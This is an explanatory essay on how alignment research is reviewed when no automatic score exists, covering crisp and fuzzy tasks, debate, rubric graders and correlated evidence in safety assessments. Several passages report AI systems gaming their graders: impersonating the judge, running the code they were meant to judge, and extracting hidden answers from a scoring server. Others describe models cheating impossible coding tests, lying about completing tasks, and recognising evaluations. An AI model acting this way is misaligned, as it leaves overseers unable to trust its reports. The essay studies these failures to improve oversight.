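# Human and debate-based review of alignment work that has no automatic score

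## What it means to judge research without a score

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and to be able to tell that it does. Researchers train models, test them, examine their internal workings and argue about what the results mean. Some of this work can be scored automatically, as when a proof checker accepts or rejects a mathematical proof. Much of the rest can't, because nobody can write a program that reads a description of an experiment and determines whether it is well designed. That work needs a judge, which may be a person, a panel or another AI model.

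Ground truth is the known correct answer used to check a judgement, such as the textbook's answer to a school arithmetic problem. The alignment researcher Jan Leike is most interested in questions where it is missing. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI, Leike (2024) describes yes-or-no questions that have a true answer, but not one available to the people asking. An example is whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. People then work with proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for the property they care about. Leike puts alignment research in the same class because it often lacks ground truth labels for good or correct work.

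The terms for this difference, "crisp" and "fuzzy", are also Leike's, from his November 2024 post "Crisp and fuzzy tasks" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives working definitions. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success on which experts agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and many jobs contain some of each. For example, a program can check that new software passes its tests, but whether the code will be easy to maintain is a fuzzy question.

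Fuzzy tasks are not always hard to judge. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down the rule for deciding. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term hard-to-supervise for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Such flaws are worse than random mistakes because having more reviewers vote reduces random mistakes but doesn't correct a blind spot the reviewers share. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought light must travel through. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that alignment research is full of hard-to-supervise tasks.

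### An experiment on honesty

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model is honest, and a team member, or an AI system working for the team, writes a proposal for an experiment. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a good example to follow. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. A model's beliefs can't be observed directly, so the researchers infer them from the answers the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive.

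The proposal follows that pattern. It lists 1,000 factual propositions, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. For each one, the team asks the model a neutral question three times and, if the answers agree, records them as the model's belief. The team then applies pressure, for instance by asking for a press statement on behalf of a client who would gain from a false figure. A second model reads the statement and notes which figure it asserts. The team counts every contradiction of the recorded belief as a lie. If the model lies in no more than 2% of cases, the team will call it honest and assume that a successor trained the same way is honest too.

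A program can check a fair amount of this, including whether the code runs, the lies are totalled correctly, the statistics are right and the sample is large enough. With n independent cases and an observed rate p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.0044, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±0.9 percentage points. The second model's reading can also be checked. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and found that their automated pipeline agreed with the hand labels 86.4% of the time. The remaining 13.6% is a worrying error rate if the threshold is 2%.

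A separate question is whether the test measures honesty at all. Ren and colleagues argue that many supposed honesty tests measure accuracy, that is, whether the model's beliefs are true. Across 27 models, they found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A team that mistook accuracy for honesty would have concluded that bigger models are more honest. A pressure prompt that cites "new evidence" for the false figure may also change the model's mind, in which case its statement isn't a lie. And since the proposal counts only false assertions, a model that misleads by leaving things out gets a perfect score. Whether that is acceptable depends on the team's purpose, and no calculation on the data will settle it.

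The model may also have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had twelve models classify 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Trivial details can reveal a test. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts with placeholder names like "ABC Company", and Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that saves its test in a file named `scheming_test.py`, where the model under test can see it.

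A program can therefore measure how recognisable a test is, but how much that number should lower confidence in the 2% result is still a matter of judgement. Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they wonder about it unprompted or act on the suspicion. Informed people have reached different conclusions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced its awareness of being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. Leike, who works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that awareness of testing had a minor effect on the company's alignment measurements compared with the real improvement in its models.

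Findings about current models may not hold for a successor that does not exist yet. Trends in this area have reversed before. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated popular errors more often, but Ren and colleagues note that scores rose again with still larger models. Li and colleagues found that the newest release in each commercial model family they tested was the best at telling tests from real use, so the next model may recognize a press-statement scenario as a test even if it passes for real today.

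### Ways to review the proposal

The oldest method is direct human review. One or more experts read the proposal, look through a sample of the prompts and say whether the experiment would show what the team wants to know. A careful reader might catch the prompts that cite new evidence. Such review takes a lot of time. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had three experts assess each of 100 pairs of machine-learning research plans, which took 225 hours at 45 minutes per reading. Review is also limited by what people can evaluate. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) pointed out that AI systems can do increasingly difficult tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise to match.

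A model can instead grade the work against a written rubric. Goel and colleagues had a model write ten requirements for each research goal from a published paper. They also gave the grader seven general guidelines, including that a plan should have no overlooked flaws. A requirement counts as met only if the grader finds no guideline violated in the relevant part of the plan. For the honesty proposal, one requirement might be "establishes the model's belief before applying pressure". The score is the share of requirements met, so a proposal that meets eight of the ten scores 0.8. This method is fast and repeatable, but if no requirement covers misleading by omission, the score won't reflect a proposal's failure to address it. Deciding whether each requirement is met is also a fuzzy judgement. When Goel and colleagues gave three leading models the same guidelines as their human experts, the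 models' majority verdict matched the experts' with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They conclude that the grading is noisy for any single plan but useful over many.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker supervisor correctly judge the work of a stronger system. Much of it rests on the principle, as Leike puts it, that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, most people can tell a good smartphone from a bad one but could never build either. Leike acknowledges exceptions, most obviously in cryptography, but claims that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

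The simplest application is a critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. Leike observed that finding a bug in a large program is hard, but checking a reported bug is much easier if someone points to the line and explains what goes wrong. A critic reading the honesty proposal might report that 300 of the pressure prompts use placeholder company names, and a reviewer could confirm that in a minute. The reviewer still has to decide how much it matters, and can't be sure that the critic has reported the worst fault.

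In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer before the judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes it as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person sees one model's answer and nobody argues back. Experimenters assign the consultant the right or the wrong answer with equal probability, so they can measure how often a judge accepts a confident argument for a wrong answer. A consultant assigned to defend the honesty proposal would explain why 1,000 propositions are enough and why press statements are a realistic setting, but it would have no reason to mention omissions.

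In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who decides which is right. In some versions each debater defends a different answer, while in others one debater produces a piece of work and the second attacks it. One side might say that an experiment measures honesty, and the other that a model could pass it by staying silent about damaging facts. The first side must then show a safeguard in the design or argue that omissions don't matter here, so the judge can focus on that point instead of assessing the whole proposal alone. The attacker doesn't have to be fair, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in the Google DeepMind team's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest case available whatever the truth. An audience member at Leike's 2023 talk knew the method from daily life, where someone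 who hears hard-to-follow claims about quantum gravity can get two physicists to argue with each other. Theorists have proved that debate favours the truth under certain assumptions about the judge, but the proofs don't show whether real judges meet those assumptions.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

A verdict on a proposal helps the team decide whether to run the experiment, and developers can also use verdicts to train the model that writes the proposals. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output gets a numerical score (the reward), and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. When no program can compute the reward, developers can use another model's verdict instead. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

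A grader's mistakes do more damage in training than in a single review. Suppose a grader initially approves one in twenty flawed proposals. If its approvals are used to train a model, those proposals receive as much reward as sound ones, so the model learns to write more like them, and the share of flawed proposals that get through rises even though the grader has not changed. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task well.

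*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) documents reward hacking on competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers had the correct answers but kept them out of the training. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. Reward kept rising while the proportion of correct answers peaked and then fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the trained model's solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers trained a critic to argue against each solution, the judge's verdicts kept agreeing with the correct answers for much longer, although in early trials without a word limit the critic also learned to win by exploiting the judge.

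Goel and colleagues saw a milder form of the same thing with research plans, which are closer to the honesty proposal. They trained a model on rubric scores from a frozen copy of itself. After about 120 training steps, those scores kept climbing but began to diverge from the scores of a stronger model outside the training. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which they suspect was fooling the weaker grader. They used the version from step 100, and human experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, so training on fuzzy verdicts improved the plans up to a point. They could roughly locate that point only because they had a stronger grader, and they acknowledge that a developer training the strongest model available would not have one.

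A team that trained a model to write honesty experiments would have no answer key, and it couldn't tell from a rising score whether the proposals were improving or the grader was being fooled. The reasons for trusting the grader's verdicts therefore have to come from other sources. Proofs about debate establish what it would achieve with a specified kind of judge. Experiments with human and model judges mostly use questions whose answers the experimenters know, so that they can count the judges' mistakes. Studies of expert reviewers show how far specialists agree about research and how often they identify the work that proves sound. AI developers already make such judgements when they decide whether a model is safe to release, usually with no ground truth to check them against.

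## Why some alignment judgements resist automatic scoring

Before a developer deploys a new model, someone has to judge the model as a whole, and an experiment on honesty supplies only part of the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement an overall safety assessment, which draws on all the evidence to estimate how likely a model is to be unsafe. It may be a written safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. Their concern is scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The assessment also has to be calibrated, so that if an assessor gives many models a 5% chance of scheming, about one in twenty of them are schemers.

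Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan for automating alignment research in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next generation and write its safety assessment. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents. Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that no agent sabotages the research. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next generation, because the developer would know about that failure. They worry that research could look convincing but contain serious errors nobody has noticed, leading a developer to confidently deploy a dangerous model.

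### Proxies and what they stand for

A developer who wants a model to be better at programming can train it, test it on programming problems, change the training and try again. The test is close to the ability the developer wants. The equivalent test for alignment would be to give a model a real chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers measure proxies. They run honesty tests, read signals from inside the network, try to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming) and study model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw.

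Suppose a team trains fifty small models to hide a goal and builds a detector that identifies 48 of them. A program can count the 48. But the team wants to know whether the detector would work on a much larger model, which might have acquired a hidden goal without anybody planting it, and no program can work out how similar the two cases are. Bowkis and colleagues cite the relevance of this kind of experiment, called a model-organism experiment, as a judgement that stays difficult even after someone has broken a larger question into parts. An expert who misjudges that relevance can invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment.

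Work that looks mechanical also involves judgement. An AI agent doing red teaming has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a setting where they might appear, interpret the transcripts and decide how to present the results. A reader told only that the model misbehaved in 1% of trials can't tell how much that figure depends on those choices.

One possible solution is to train an AI researcher on related tasks that do have answers, and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues consider an agent meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Its developers can't score the designs, so they train it to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests. If those tests ignore misleading omissions, as the honesty proposal did, the agent could predict every result correctly and learn nothing about omissions. The developers couldn't check whether the training had improved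 its designs, because they still couldn't judge the designs.

### Ten passes and one shared assumption

An overall safety assessment combines many results, which is difficult because their errors usually aren't independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent is not scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model, a theory in which training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If the theory is a poor guide to the new agent, all ten conclusions are in doubt, even if a reviewer would find no other mistake in any of the papers.

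Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. A team runs ten tests on a model. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe model passes each with probability 0.3. Before testing, the team thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It passes all ten. If the tests are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(unsafe | ten passes) = 0.3¹⁰ / (0.3¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.000017,

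or about 0.002%. (The equal prior probabilities cancel out.)

Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption, and that there is a 10% chance it is false. If it is false, an unsafe model passes as easily as a safe one. The chance that an unsafe model passes all ten is then

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0349,

while the chance that a safe model does so is still 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.3487. The probability that the model is unsafe is therefore 0.0349 / (0.0349 + 0.3487), or about 9%. That is more than 5,000 times the first answer, from the same ten passes.

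Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem:

| Tests passed | Chance the model is unsafe, if the tests are independent | Chance the model is unsafe, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 20 | under 0.0000001% | 9.1% |

The last column never falls below one in eleven, or 9.1%. One more test with the same pass rates that doesn't depend on the assumption would lower this to 3.2%. The ten passes also raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%. An unsafe model would almost never pass ten working tests, so a perfect record is some evidence that the tests don't work.

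The final answer depends almost entirely on the 10%, which is somebody's estimate. Replacing it with 1% gives about a 1% chance that the model is unsafe, and replacing it with 30% gives about a 23% chance. A program can do this arithmetic, but the test results don't contain the estimate it needs.

Real bodies of research are harder to model than this example. Agents trained on the same data, or against the same grader, can pick up the same biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and papers share methods. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. These dependencies can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and they would all fail with the first model that could.

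The paper discusses several possible remedies. Bayesian belief networks, which diagram how the probability of each claim depends on others, can represent correlations, but only those that someone has thought of and drawn in. A developer could also have an agent pick out a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. A more unusual proposal is to have an agent produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. The new studies would be scored on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could check these few studies more carefully than the full body of research. However, the score measures agreement with the original conclusions, so the new studies could score well by reproducing a mistake that all those conclusions share.

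Debate has difficulty here too. In the original proposal, the debaters break a claim into a chain of deductive steps, and the judge can reject the claim after finding one bad step. A safety assessment, however, combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the example above, a judge could rule correctly on each of the ten tests and still arrive at 0.002%. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing scalable oversight methods don't deal with this satisfactorily.

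Someone also has to decide which research to do. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the important hard-to-supervise tasks, because it requires judging whether each line of work is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. In the example, the most valuable next step was a test of a different kind. A reviewer who checks the ten existing papers one at a time could approve them all without noticing that this test was missing.

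### Errors in AI-written research

Human researchers make all of these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-written research may be harder to find. One reason is that training selects for work that reviewers approve. Suppose a model's papers contain 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' verdicts might remove those 80 and leave the other 20. The papers would be better, but reviewers would find nothing wrong and might conclude that no errors remained.

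AI systems may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might give a test file a revealing name, which a reviewer could check in seconds if they thought of it. A subtler problem is that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small stylistic clues, so a model under test might work out that another model wrote the scenario, even if a human reader saw nothing suspicious in it.

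Automation also increases the amount of research. Reviewers under pressure to keep up may check each paper less carefully, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden correlations. If agents begin to design the metrics that other agents optimise, a flaw in one metric will affect all the research that relies on it. Eventually, some arguments may use concepts that people can't understand.

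The evidence on current systems supports only part of this. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models from earlier in 2026 produced misleading work under difficult conditions. But the developers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They predict from how training works that later errors will be harder to catch than human ones, but they don't measure this.

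### Feedback that is both direct and safe

Scientists have always made errors of judgement, such as believing in the aether, and have usually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues credit this to repeated testing, which works well in physics but less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They doubt that alignment researchers can rely on it, because the test that exposes a bad safety assessment may be the deployment of a dangerous model.

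In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note to colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin (2026) develops this point by describing a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works, but the patient may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients. Most fields have some options between those extremes.

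Griffin argues that work on AI capabilities has good options of this kind. A research idea is hard to judge in isolation, but a good one eventually improves performance on benchmarks. Even a fuzzy product, such as a document on company culture, might affect profits, which a company can measure. A failed attempt costs money or brings legal trouble, but the company can try again. Griffin claims only that the feedback is fairly safe; the resulting system may not be. In alignment, nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct it. The safe alternatives are indirect, and some, such as whether research looks good to human evaluators, are risky to optimise.

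Griffin concludes that if that difference persists while AI systems improve one another, automated alignment could fail even though the problem was solvable in principle. Griffin says only that alignment "might not" have such feedback, and treats the search for suitable tasks as the central question. The note isn't independent support for Bowkis and colleagues, who thank Griffin for contributing substantially to the core content of their paper.

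Some alignment work has quick and safe feedback, so whether it can be scored automatically depends on the kind of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, separates alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once researchers have some idea of what to aim for. Conceptual research works out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data.

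Cotton-Barratt classes metric design as conceptual research. The same people usually design a metric and run the experiments, and the design is often the hardest part. But an AI system that can run experiments on any subject can also run alignment experiments, while nothing comparable shows whether a new metric captures the right thing. In the honesty proposal, asking the 1,000 questions and counting the contradictions would be empirical work, while deciding whether a misleading omission should count as dishonest would be conceptual.

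Cotton-Barratt expects empirical work to be automated largely as a by-product of automating AI research in general, which makes it more urgent to specify what the experiments should measure. Cotton-Barratt also describes a situation in which developers are better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment. Choosing the training method with the best score could then produce a less aligned model than following the developers' best judgement.

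### Is checking easier than doing?

If alignment research is much easier to check than to produce, a few people can supervise a great deal of work by AI systems. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, from December 2022, is the fullest defence of that view by Leike, who then worked at OpenAI. It argues that checking is easier than doing in very different areas. A completed sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, and most computer scientists believe that a large class of formal problems has this property. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play at that level. Companies judge their employees' work in far less time than the work takes, and if those judgements were worthless, firms that skipped them would do better.

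For research, Leike cites an experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. By Leike's estimate, writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take twelve. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of them would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't establish that the committees were right, since they may share a blind spot. But the experiment does suggest that reviewers can judge some of a paper's quality in far less time than it took to write.

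Leike also argues that anyone who hopes human researchers will solve alignment already relies on people's ability to recognise good alignment research. Without that ability, a person who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it separately. This is a good reply to someone who trusts human research and rejects AI research on principle, but it doesn't show that people have the ability.

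Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests that checking a colleague's work may be easier than checking an AI system's because people judge the source as well as the product. A detective who hears a long and consistent alibi believes it partly because few suspects could invent one. A manager's review might catch a programmer's honest mistakes but miss bugs hidden on purpose, and that is good enough if the manager has reason to trust the programmer. Reviewers often know that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but they may not know this about an AI system, so they need more evidence from the work itself.

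Leike acknowledges that someone who wants to deceive a reviewer can produce work that is much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in a model. A reviewer who doesn't know this could read malicious training code and miss the flaw. Leike also leaves open how much easier it is to check work than to produce it without real-world feedback. If code might be dangerous to run, a reviewer has to judge it by reading, and writing code from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

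Human review can fail even without deliberate deception. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's essays from 2022, objects that selecting research that looks promising to human reviewers also selects research that fools them, which is reward hacking with people as the graders. On this view, people's skill at checking ordinary papers doesn't help, because the papers they receive will come from a process that has adapted to their mistakes. Leike answers that every proxy fails if pushed too far but can be useful before then. The training on research-plan rubrics improved the plans only up to a point, which is consistent with both positions.

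Another objection is that a superhuman system might produce correct work that it can't justify to people. Leike would have reviewers discard such work. For example, if a program relies on a claim that the AI system can't support with evidence, the developer uses a slower program instead. Leike thinks alignment research can tolerate large losses of this kind. The rule protects a developer as long as some adequate solution can be explained, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that there may be no such solution for superintelligence.

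Carlsmith thinks the answer depends on how people can evaluate the research. Some work aims to improve a number, while other work resembles ordinary science, where people argue about what a result means but can make predictions and run another experiment. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about both, and notes that alignment researchers have unusually good access to what they study. They can inspect a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and repeat experiments as fast as a computer can run them.

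Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't belong in this category because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Philosophy and long-range forecasting lack such checks when people need to evaluate the work, and disagreements in those fields last much longer. Carlsmith counts theories of agency, descriptions of possible threats and safety cases as conceptual research. A safety case can cite hundreds of experiments, but no experiment shows whether its author has combined their results correctly.

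Carlsmith hopes that empirical work can make conceptual work easier to evaluate. Automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on oversight methods, study how models behave on tasks that people can't judge, and improve the tools for looking inside the models. But if designing metrics is itself conceptual work, as Cotton-Barratt says, the automated researchers would need help with a conceptual problem before they could begin. Carlsmith's plan may still work, because people could supply the first metrics and improve them as they learned more, but it would depend on human judgement from the start.

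By January 2026 Leike had become more optimistic about automation, despite a setback on fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve a model's reasoning didn't help. Leike doesn't think this rules out automated alignment research, because researchers have already made many parts of it measurable. For example, some oversight methods are scored by performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between a weak baseline and an upper reference score that a method closes. For models in use, an AI auditor can try to provoke misbehaviour while another model grades the transcripts.

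Leike adds that the first automated researchers need only match human ones, so human experts will be able to understand their work. Anthropic's alignment researchers spend a small part of their time on decisions that rest on research taste. If models have poor taste, they can try many ideas, keep the most interesting findings and replicate them repeatedly.

This is a strong case for automating much of the daily work, but a weaker answer to Bowkis and colleagues, because a decision that takes little time can have large effects. A metric chosen in an afternoon might determine what hundreds of agents do for a month. Replication helps with accidental errors, but repeating an experiment with the same model and assumption would be like adding rows to the table above. Leike also accepts that current methods will work less well once models do things that people can't understand, and calls this the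 hard problem that remains unsolved.

People who agree that checking is difficult still disagree about what follows. In August 2026 Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate and a co-author of the paper with Bowkis, met the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for a 90-minute public discussion. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky saying early in the discussion that superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

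The argument about feedback supports Yudkowsky. If the decisive test comes only with a superintelligent system, an institution that learns from its failures may not get a second attempt, and better reviewers wouldn't change that. But people can start studying the quality of review before such a system exists, which supports Irving. In his paper with Bowkis, Irving proposes experiments in which non-experts use AI assistance to judge questions that specialists can already answer. He also proposes giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the experimenters know answers the agents haven't seen. These experiments could show that a method fails, or that it helps with known kinds of error. They can't fully answer Yudkowsky's pessimism, because the method would still have to work on systems more capable than the specialists.

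Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and helped to invent training on human feedback. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from November, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help only for the next few generations of models, and that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves during a period of very rapid progress. Better graders could make that more likely by keeping the systems that do the research reliable for longer. People would then have to decide whether the solution was sound, probably with little time and no safe way to test it first.

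## Trials of benchmarks and model graders in place of reviewers

Leike's case for automating alignment research rests partly on tasks for which researchers already have numerical scores. Two studies from 2026 tested how much progress AI agents make on such tasks when a score replaces the reviewer. Both came at least partly from the Anthropic Fellows Program.

### Performance gap recovered

The earlier study concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model labels training examples for a larger, more capable model. Some of the labels are wrong, and researchers want to know how well the larger model can do despite the errors. The small model stands in for people, and the larger one for an AI system that knows more than they do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced the problem and a score called performance gap recovered (PGR). PGR combines three results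 on the same test: the small model's score (weak), the larger model's score after training on the small model's labels (weak-to-strong), and the larger model's score after training on correct labels (strong ceiling).

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model gets 60% right, and the larger one gets 75% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 means that it did as well with the small model's labels as with correct ones. Experimenters need correct labels both to train the larger model for comparison and to mark the test, so they can calculate PGR only for questions whose answers they know.

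In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, at a cost of about $18,000.

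The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too crude.

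The agents also gamed the score. On maths, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some extracted hidden answers from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. Test data from a different source, a common safeguard, didn't reliably expose the problem, because some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code datasets also worked on the new data.

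Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. They also report spending far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. This supports Leike's view that checking is easier than doing, at least for methods people can still follow.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train bad behaviour out of a model, a task closer to a developer's daily work. The study covered ten kinds of failure in small, freely available models. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, picked a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. Once a monitoring model had approved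 the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

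This resembles PGR, except that the upper reference is a perfect score rather than another model's result. The program then took the geometric mean of the k shares, which is the kth root of their product. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, while an ordinary average would be 57%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easy ones.

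Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. For each failure, they also kept another benchmark in files that the agents had no permission to read. For deception, the agents optimised for three parts of MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, and the hidden benchmark was DeceptionBench. They also audited selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario, converses with the model under test and grades its worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

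The best methods closed between about a quarter of the gap and nearly all of it:

| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model believes is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
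| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape a text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
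| Sycophancy | Abandoning the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

On the hidden benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Behaviour was also safer in the Petri audits for almost every failure and length of conversation. The audit results are less prone to selection bias, because the team had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

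The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check on the models' other abilities, because with only 200 test items it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

To compare the agents with humans, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

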